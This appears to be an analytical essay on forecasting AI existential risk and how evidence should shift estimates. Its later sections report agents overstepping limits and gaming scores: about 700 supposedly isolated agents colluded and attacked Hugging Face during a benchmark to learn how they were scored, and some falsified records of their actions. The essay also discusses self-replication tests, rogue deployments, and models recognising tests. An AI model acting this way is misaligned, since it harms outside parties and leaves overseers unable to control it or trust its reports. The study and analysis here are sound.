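One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning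 the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A consistent person expects her own estimate to stay the same on average, but she can still expect the gap between her estimate and someone else's to narrow if they disagree about how the crux will turn out. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. They agree that the chance would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% otherwise, so they will nearly agree once they know whether it did. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Alice therefore expects Bob's estimate to fall to about 1.6% on average, and Bob expects Alice's to rise to nearly 40%.

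Going by the group medians, the real participants, unlike Alice and Bob, would still be about 24 points apart if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, and about 23 if they didn't. The sceptics could hardly have predicted a much bigger change in their own estimates, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance that it will rise above 1%. Otherwise, her average future estimate would be higher than her present one. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the two sides might interpret the same finding differently. A sceptic might assume, for example, that the models had met the criteria only on a technicality.

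A crux that closes only 5% of the gap could still change a decision. A sceptic at 0.1% would reject the cheap policy from the running example, which costs 1% of a year's world output and breaks even at a risk of 0.5%. At 1% she would adopt it, because its expected benefit would be twice its cost. She thinks there is a 1% chance of the finding that would raise her estimate that far, so learning the answer before deciding is worth 0.01% of a year's world output to her, or more than $10 billion. For the costly policy, the answer is worth nothing to the median member of either group, because the sceptic would stay far below the break-even risk of 7.5% and the concerned participant far above it.

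Participants also said they would be influenced by people like themselves. The median concerned estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs by 2030, whereas the median sceptic wouldn't react. The median sceptic would go up to 1% if the typical superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted these people to change their minds only for good reasons than that they were conforming. If so, persuading the rest of a group may require first persuading its most trusted members.

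### The next thousand years

The two sides' estimates were much closer when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and added cases in which AI halves the human population or makes people's lives very bad. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these things would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Some sceptics thought that a system would also need strong physical abilities to do great damage, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people.

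This agreement about the distant future doesn't imply agreement about what to do now. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century. Even if every harm on the list were as bad as the catastrophe in the running example, that would be too low to justify the costly policy based on this century's risk alone. The concerned group, however, expected most of the danger before 2100.

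The disagreement about this century remained large when the question included catastrophes that many people would survive. The median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups disagree partly because of beliefs that aren't specific to AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what humans did to other large mammals and concluded that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous to whoever was there before. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

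Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this showed a difference in worldview. One argued that it did only if the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only on AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the record. On this view, the concerned group used long arguments because their position required them, not because they generally preferred theory.

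A third reader accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped them. He said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. This is a reasonable starting point, but those records come mostly from forecasts of up to two years, so they are weaker evidence of how well superforecasters judge arguments about the rest of the century.

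The sceptics said that a demonstration that real systems have the dangerous abilities the theory predicts would change their minds. This suggests that even a much longer debate over the theory would have achieved little.

### An evening at Harvard

People who have never thought much about the subject may change their estimates more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then took questions for 35 minutes from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and for 13 minutes from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's survey answers before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would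 cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered theirs. The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

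| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The familiar and unfamiliar groups started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the unfamiliar group's estimates moved more. The fall in the experts' estimates is based on only two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative.

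The newcomers changed their estimates more in an hour than the sceptics of 2023 did in a median of 80 hours. People with settled views may have already heard the arguments, and even a good argument shouldn't change someone's estimate again once she has taken it into account. The sceptics' smaller change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were closed to argument.

It is also unclear whether the newcomers learned something true. Their confidence rose more than anyone else's, and Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but an audience won over by a skilled speaker would also feel surer. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who have just listened to a warning may feel they ought to report more worry. If such evenings predictably raise newcomers' estimates,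 they don't meet Skyrms's condition for learning. A single evening can't show whether the rise is predictable, because everyone heard the same arguments, and good arguments would also have moved them in the same direction.

The survey would have missed many of the changes in people's estimates that matter for policy. Its lowest answer was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 4%, past the break-even point of the cheap policy, would have counted as unchanged. The choice of answers can also influence the estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect had surprised them, though he expected it to be smaller among forecasters and experts.

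### What agreement would be worth

These results don't show that debate is useless. The 2023 project chose its sceptics from people whose estimates were still below 1% in the tournament, which excluded anyone whom the earlier arguments had moved past that point. Its 11 sceptics were also too few to rule out occasional large changes. None finished above 2%, but if debates like this moved one sceptic in ten past that level, a group of 11 would still include no such person about 31% of the time.

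Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually end with one side conceding either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is progress that someone comparing only before-and-after estimates could easily miss. Ezra Karger, who helped organise both forecasting projects, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates rarely state the beliefs they start from, and that he wanted to make those beliefs visible.

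Agreement about the probability has no value as information if no decision depends on it. Suppose a debate moved a sceptic from 0.1% to 5% and a concerned participant from 20% to 10%. The debate would have closed three quarters of the gap, but the sceptic would still reject the costly policy and the concerned participant would still adopt it. Agreement can do harm if people reach it by splitting the difference. If both settled on 10% without learning anything, the sceptic would support the policy, and adopting it would waste 14.8% of a year's world output if the low-risk account is right.

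A debate that changes nobody's estimate can still be valuable if it shows which evidence to look for. Suppose a funder plans to pay for the study that is right 55% of the time, which is worth nothing to the decision-maker. If the debate leads the funder to choose the one that is right 80% of the time instead, it has added value equal to 3.4% of a year's world output, less any difference in what the studies cost.

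## Can forecasting research find the questions whose answers matter?

The cruxes in the 2023 debate came from pairs of opponents trying to explain why they disagreed. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also interviewed people one at a time about what would change their own estimates. It then scored the resulting questions by how much the answers would change a forecaster's estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

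### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most of the experts had worked directly on AI risk, and 13 of them put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date, often 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot if they happened. Each interviewee chose one event, imagined that it had happened, and looked for a further warning sign at a later date, such as 2050, and then another. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and every path ends in a new estimate of the risk. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their questions was among the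 most informative.

Most of these events were too vague to forecast. For example, one interviewee imagined AI excluding many people from some important part of life, as a blacklist does. The institute's question writers turned this into a question whose answer would be "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The interviews produced 75 questions in all.

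Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. All eight had taken part in the 2023 debate and had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The researchers used these judgements, along with rankings by five colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. By the end, they had rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven concerned experts had less time and rated three or six questions each.

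For each question, a forecaster gave the chance that the answer would be "yes" and her estimate of the extinction risk if it was. These two numbers and her present estimate determine what her estimate should be if the answer is "no", because her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one. Forecasters found this hard, and their first answers often implied that the event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all.

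### How the score works

Write $U$ for extinction caused by AI and $c$ for a "yes" answer. The distance between a new estimate $q$ and an old estimate $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from statistics:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is the improvement in her logarithmic score (a common measure of a forecast's accuracy) that she should expect from switching from $p$ to $q$, if $q$ is right. The informativeness score is the average distance over the two possible answers:

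$$V = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

A shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low, and so does a likely event that would hardly change anyone's mind.

The most that anyone could learn is whether extinction will actually happen. An oracle that revealed this would score

$$V_{\max} = -P(U)\ln P(U) - \big(1-P(U)\big)\ln\big(1-P(U)\big),$$

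which is the entropy of $U$, a measure of how uncertain she is now. McCaslin and colleagues report $V/V_{\max}$, the "percentage of maximum". Without this division, people who are nearly sure that AI won't cause extinction would give every question a tiny score, because they have so little uncertainty left to remove.

The institute calls $V$ the "value of information", but no policy, cost or benefit appears in the formula.

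### What the interviews found

The table gives the average percentage of maximum for some of the questions.

| Question | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their assets, elections, travel or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
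| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups could soon afford to make an extinction-level pathogen | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
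| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes a demanding Turing test (platform question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Before 2040, an AI matches graduate students in an exam (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the platform questions, according to the superforecasters (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain it (p = .10). Two of the popular platform questions scored essentially zero: whether AI would be able to make a full-length film on request, and whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess.

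Part of the interview questions' advantage comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected most of the interview questions because somebody had already judged them informative, and the platform questions because many people had forecast on them. The advantage also appears only in the sceptics' ratings. The concerned experts rated only two platform questions, but one of them ranked third among the 13 questions they saw.

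The experts generally learned most from questions about alignment, and the superforecasters from questions about concrete harm. About half of the topic labels the researchers gave to platform questions concerned AI capabilities or investment, and only 7% concerned harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track capabilities and investment may be giving them too much weight, at least as signs of existential risk. Their sample of experts is too small to establish this.

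### How stable are the scores?

The eight superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.03, which is practically zero. Everyone who rated the question about deep-learning revenue in the first round scored it zero, but in the later round it ranked second among the 2030 questions.

Differences between the two rounds explain some of the change. People had one minute per question in the first round and about twenty in the second, and a few questions were reworded. But the concerned experts' results also suggest that it is hard to guess which questions will seem informative. The colleagues who stood in for them knew them well, yet a question the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the early rankings came second among the experts' own 2030 questions.

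Scores for the questions due by 2050 or later look far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but much of that correlation probably comes from one person who gave the question about a million deaths an extremely high score both times. Apart from that question and the one about power-seeking, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

Single answers also had a large effect on the rankings. The question about people being shut out of assets and elections got its score of 3.55% mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven expected, on average, no change in their estimates. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage over platform questions would be roughly sixfold.

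The evidence therefore supports using the interviews as a source of questions more strongly than it supports any particular ranking. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group. A funder who paid to answer the top-scoring question could easily be following one person's passing opinion.

### An informative question can be worthless

Even a perfectly stable score wouldn't show whether an answer would improve a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much information their best questions contain with two example cruxes, one for a concerned forecaster and one for a sceptic. Each event has a 20% chance of happening. The last two rows of the table add what the answers would be worth for the costly and cheap policies from the running example, as a percentage of a year's world output.

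| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Worth for the costly policy (break-even 7.5%) | 0.52 | 0 |
| Worth for the cheap policy (break-even 0.5%) | 0 | 0.14 |

The concerned forecaster would adopt the costly policy today. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2% and the policy's benefit falls to 12.4, so she saves 2.6 by dropping it. The event has a one-in-five chance of happening, so the answer is worth 0.52 to her. She would keep the cheap policy either way. The sceptic would reject the costly policy even at an estimate of 3.37%, but he would adopt the cheap one today. If the event doesn't happen, which has a four-in-five chance, he can drop the cheap policy and save 0.18, so the answer is worth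 0.14 to him.

The sceptic's crux is almost twice as informative, but it is worth nothing for the costly policy, where the most is at stake. The superforecaster whose answer scored 25% is a more extreme case. This person's estimate is 0.1%, so they would reject the costly policy now but adopt it if the event happened, for a net gain of 5. The event has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so learning the answer is worth 0.025. That is about a twentieth as much as the concerned forecaster's crux is worth, although the score is nearly five times as high.

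The score does have a link to decisions. Let $W(t)$ be the worth of an answer, divided by 200, to someone considering a policy that removes a tenth of the risk and breaks even at $t$. Then

$$V = \int_0^1 \frac{W(t)}{t(1-t)}\,dt.$$

The score adds up the answer's value at every possible break-even probability, giving the most weight to those near 0 and 1. A break-even probability of 0.1% counts about 70 times as much as one of 7.5%. This could suit a funder who doesn't know which policies governments will consider. Anyone who does know would do better to look at the break-even probabilities of those policies. This requires no extra forecasts, because the survey already collects all the probabilities needed.

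### Answers that come too late

The score also doesn't account for when the answer arrives. The concerned experts' questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum score, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. This is one of the few differences in the study that chance doesn't easily explain (p = .043). Yet if the concerned group in the 2023 debate is right that AI will be the main force shaping the future by 2045, an answer in 2070 will come too late to improve any decision.

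The answers to some of the questions also depend on what governments do. The superforecasters' top question is whether AI will kill more than a million people and the world will then fail to reduce the danger. Nobody could answer the second part until governments had already chosen their response.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction more likely if AI gave the world a serious warning. But a warning might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk, and one reader of the summary wondered why the experts were so confident that the risk would still be higher overall. A government choosing its response needs a separate estimate of how dangerous AI would be after the warning if it did nothing, because the experts' answers already include whatever response they expect.

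Several warnings together may matter more than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of four of their best questions. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened, which is enough to justify the costly policy. But they gave only a 2.82% chance that both the million deaths and the cheap pathogens would happen, so all four events together must be even less likely.

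By the time of this follow-up in early 2024, two of the seven had raised their own estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been either the events of the intervening months or the exercise of working through the scenarios. Neither person would have chosen differently on the cheap policy or the costly one.

### Do track records show whom to believe?

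Forecasting research can also help show whose estimates deserve trust. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Among the superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

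Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
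| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So we can't correct their forecasts simply by assuming that they expect too little from new technology.

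The experts were closer on AI, but that doesn't show they are also closer on the risk of extinction. Across the tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest.

A clear pattern could have been valuable. Suppose track records pointed to the right account of AI risk two times in three. If they favoured the sceptics, the decision-maker would lower her estimate from 10.05% to 6.7% and drop the costly policy. Checking the records would therefore have been worth about 0.8% of a year's world output to her. As things are, choosing the best forecasters leaves her with much the same spread of opinion as before.

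The four AI results are still evidence about timing. Faster progress may mean that any danger from very capable AI will come sooner, though it doesn't settle whether such AI would be dangerous. A 20% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century was too low to justify the long pause considered earlier. If the same 20% were spread over the next three decades instead, the risk would be about 7% per decade, above the pause's break-even point of 4.3%.

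More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A decision-maker who finds the low-risk and high-risk accounts equally likely might treat 1% as the probability under the first and 9% as the probability under the second. If Bostrom says yes, she should become 90% sure of the high-risk account, and her estimate of the risk rises to 18%. If he doesn't, which both groups expect, it falls only to 9.6%. Both figures are above the 7.5% threshold for adopting the costly policy, so she would adopt it either way.

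### The expert panel

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts about AI over time. It hopes the panel will help identify the most reliable forecasters. In 2026 the institute's chief executive wrote that most forecasters still seemed to be substantially underestimating AI's capabilities. He thought the evidence was less clear on how well they predicted AI's adoption, risks and effects on society.

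Few experts in industry or policy expect changes as dramatic as those that leaders of AI companies and many AI safety researchers predict. This has been a difficulty for the panel, as it was for the tournament, because testing the two views against each other requires enough forecasters who hold each. The institute therefore plans to recruit more people who expect such dramatic changes.

AI systems may eventually make this kind of research much easier. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, and its chief executive said that on current trends AI systems could match the best human forecasters in about a year. They could then answer thousands of conditional questions, whereas McCaslin and colleagues struggled to get experts to answer six. Researchers could also ask them the same question many times to see how much the answers vary. But a system that forecasts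 well over a few months would still have no track record on questions about the rest of the century.

### Is it worth the money?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the whole field. It estimates that forecasting has taken up thousands of person-years and still receives tens of millions of dollars a year. The post argues that funders could reasonably make a few early grants in the hope of a huge success, but that the same reasoning obliges them to stop if no such success appears. It says the funding continues because forecasting has become part of the culture of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that have supplied much of the money and many of the forecasters.

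In the discussion that followed, one estimate of the spending was about $25 million a year, and the author guessed that the total so far was about $100 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had recently closed its separate forecasting fund. The author welcomed this, but expected the organization's forecasting grants to stay at $5 million or more in both 2026 and 2027.

The institute's chief executive agreed that the field had fallen well short of his hopes, but argued that the institute's research had influenced AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior national security officials in the United States. He couldn't publish most of the details because they were confidential, so the institute shows its case studies to funders and lets them judge. He thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are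 similarly hard to trace. With billions of dollars going into AI policy, he thought it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out which views are right.

The critics' argument about missing successes isn't decisive, as the running example shows. Adopting the costly policy when the low-risk account is right wastes 14.8% of a year's world output, or about $15 trillion. Research that costs $25 million a year would pay for itself if each year's work had a one-in-600,000 chance of preventing that mistake. At those odds, decades could pass without a success even if the money were well spent.

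But this defence is too easy, since researchers could claim a chance that small for almost any work on AI. Funders have to compare forecasting with other uses of their money, so they need some evidence that it has changed decisions. Confidential case studies may persuade a funder who reads them, but they give outsiders no reason to change their minds.

In one of the few public examples, forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Progress on those benchmarks also turned out not to be a crux in the dispute about AI's effects, so the results would have changed few minds. According to the institute, these findings helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

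## How much can studies of AI models tell us about the risk?

The sceptics in the 2023 debate said that demonstrations on real systems would change their minds more than theory had. Researchers can now supply a good deal of this evidence. In capability tests, they measure what a model can do. In behavioural experiments, they put a model in an invented situation and observe what it does. They also investigate incidents in which a model does something harmful that nobody had planned. How far these results should change the estimate of $p$ depends more on which account of AI risk predicted them than on how alarming they are.

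### How a result moves an estimate

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Write $H$ for the high-risk account, $L$ for the low-risk account and $E$ for the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid L)}.$$

The decision-maker in the running example starts with even odds between the high-risk and low-risk accounts, so her odds after seeing the evidence equal the likelihood ratio. If a result is three times as probable under the high-risk account as under the low-risk one, she becomes 75% sure of the high-risk account, and her estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 10.05% to 15.0%. That is just enough to justify a policy that removes a tenth of the risk and costs 30% of a year's world output. She was already going to adopt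 the example's costly policy, so only a reassuring result can change that decision, and it has to be at least 1.7 times as probable under the low-risk account as under the high-risk one.

A striking result can have a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose researchers show that a leading model will lie to its users to finish a task. The low-risk account also predicts such faults, but on that account engineers find and correct them. If the chance of such a demonstration is 90% on the low-risk account and 99% on the high-risk one, the ratio is 1.1 and her estimate rises only to 10.5%. She would learn much more if researchers looked just as hard and found nothing, which is ten times as probable on the low-risk account and would lower her estimate to 1.9%.

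### What models can do

One fear about advanced AI is that a model might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measures how close models are to doing this. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model would need to be able to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new machines, get the money or computing power to run there, and keep its access while staying out of human control.

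Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. But the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. It is hard to estimate the probability of self-replication from success on these tasks. A model that managed each of the four abilities 80% of the time, independently, would manage all four only 41% of the time. It might do better if it could retry after a failure, and worse if its failures alerted someone.

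Progress on such tests is better evidence about timing than about which account is right. Both sides of the 2023 debate expected models to become very capable this century but disagreed about whether people would keep control. A test also stops being informative once most models score near the top, because a model slightly above the ceiling gets the same score as one far above it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more than the capability of AI models. METR asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

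METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm an agent could do), motive (whether it might try) and opportunity (whether it could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. METR expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months.

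On the low-risk account, safeguards keep pace with capability. So evidence about motive and opportunity is more useful than evidence about means for telling the two accounts apart. Evidence about motive and opportunity is also harder to collect, because a model with bad motives might hide them.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that would misbehave in use might behave well when it recognised a test, and the researchers would record a pass.

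Suppose a model passes a safety test 95% of the time if the low-risk account is true, with failures caused by ordinary faults. The value of a pass to the decision-maker then depends on how often a model would pass if the high-risk account were true.

| Pass rate on the high-risk account | Probability of the high-risk account after a pass | Estimate of $p$ after a pass | Costly policy after a pass | Worth of the test |
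|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.0% | drop | 5.8 |
| 35% | 26.9% | 5.5% | drop | 2.7 |
| 60% | 38.7% | 7.8% | adopt | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 10.05% | adopt | 0 |

The test's value depends on $q$, the pass rate if the high-risk account is true. If $q$ is 10%, a pass cuts the probability of that account from 50% to about 10%, and she drops the policy. If $q$ is 60%, a pass cuts it only to 39%. Her estimate is then 7.8%, still just above the break-even point of 7.5%, so she adopts the policy whatever the test shows. The test is worth $7.03 - 12.5q$ per cent of a year's world output if $q$ is below about 56%, and nothing if it is higher.

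We can translate this into how often a dangerous model recognises the test. Suppose it always passes when it recognises the test and passes one time in ten when it doesn't. The test then becomes worthless for this decision once the model recognises it slightly more than half the time.

If she repeated the test and the results were independent, a second pass at the 60% rate would lower her estimate to 5.8%, and she would drop the policy. But if a dangerous model passed the first time because it recognised the test, it will probably recognise the second one too, so the second pass adds little. For the same reason, ten papers that use similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

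She may also be unsure of the pass rate. If she thinks 10% and 60% are equally likely, she should use the average, 35%, which makes the test worth 2.7. Learning the true rate first would add only about 0.2, because half the time she would learn that the test was useless. Redesigning a test so that a dangerous model passes it 10% of the time instead of 60% would add 5.8. Research on evaluation awareness is therefore worth much more if it leads to tests that models can't recognise than if it only measures how often they recognise current tests.

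### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

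The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for other ways to get a passing score. They soon worked out the hidden strings, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

In a personal post, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. Even a very surprising event can have a modest likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on how much the event's probability differs between the two accounts. If an attack like this one had a 2% chance on the low-risk account and a 3% chance on the high-risk account, the ratio would be 1.5. The decision-maker would become 60% sure of the high-risk account, and her estimate would rise to 12.0%. She would not change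 her mind about the costly policy or the one that costs 30.

Details of the attack can support either a higher or a lower estimate of the risk. Many agents recognised that what they were doing was out of bounds and unethical, but did it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Both facts fit an account in which capable systems pursue goals their makers didn't choose. But the agents' goal was to score well on a test. In the cases METR examined, agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions said their reason was to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people. Someone who favours the low-risk account could say that OpenAI rewarded high scores and got agents that pursued them, which is a familiar kind of engineering fault.

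Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. This would be strong evidence about how such models behave if the agents had been isolated and each had decided to attack a company. But they were reading one another's messages and taking on assignments from a few organisers, so the attack is closer to one observation than to hundreds.

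The attack does support the worry behind the table of pass rates. The agents formed a theory of how OpenAI would score them and planned around it. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained some false record of what the agent had done. The falsifications METR noticed were small trials, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' theory was wrong, but a model with a more accurate theory might pass a safety test it should fail.

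The investigation left out much of what would distinguish the two accounts. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to cover these questions and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

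We can estimate what a longer inquiry might be worth. Suppose the decision-maker is now 60% sure of the high-risk account, and a repair would prevent a recurrence 80% of the time if the low-risk account is right and 30% of the time if the high-risk one is. If the repair works, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls to 7.3%, lower than before the attack, and she drops the costly policy. If it fails, her estimate rises to 16.8%, and she adopts the policy that costs 30. The attack alone would have changed neither decision. Knowing the result of the repair before deciding on the more expensive policy is worth about 1.8% of a year's world output.

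### Has the leading crux been met?

One of the best cruxes from the 2023 debate was whether evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models could spread and survive on their own. Rosenberg and colleagues set strict criteria for this. METR or a similar project must conclude that the models can make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help, gather what they need to run those copies, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must show this in real conditions or close simulations. If projects disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

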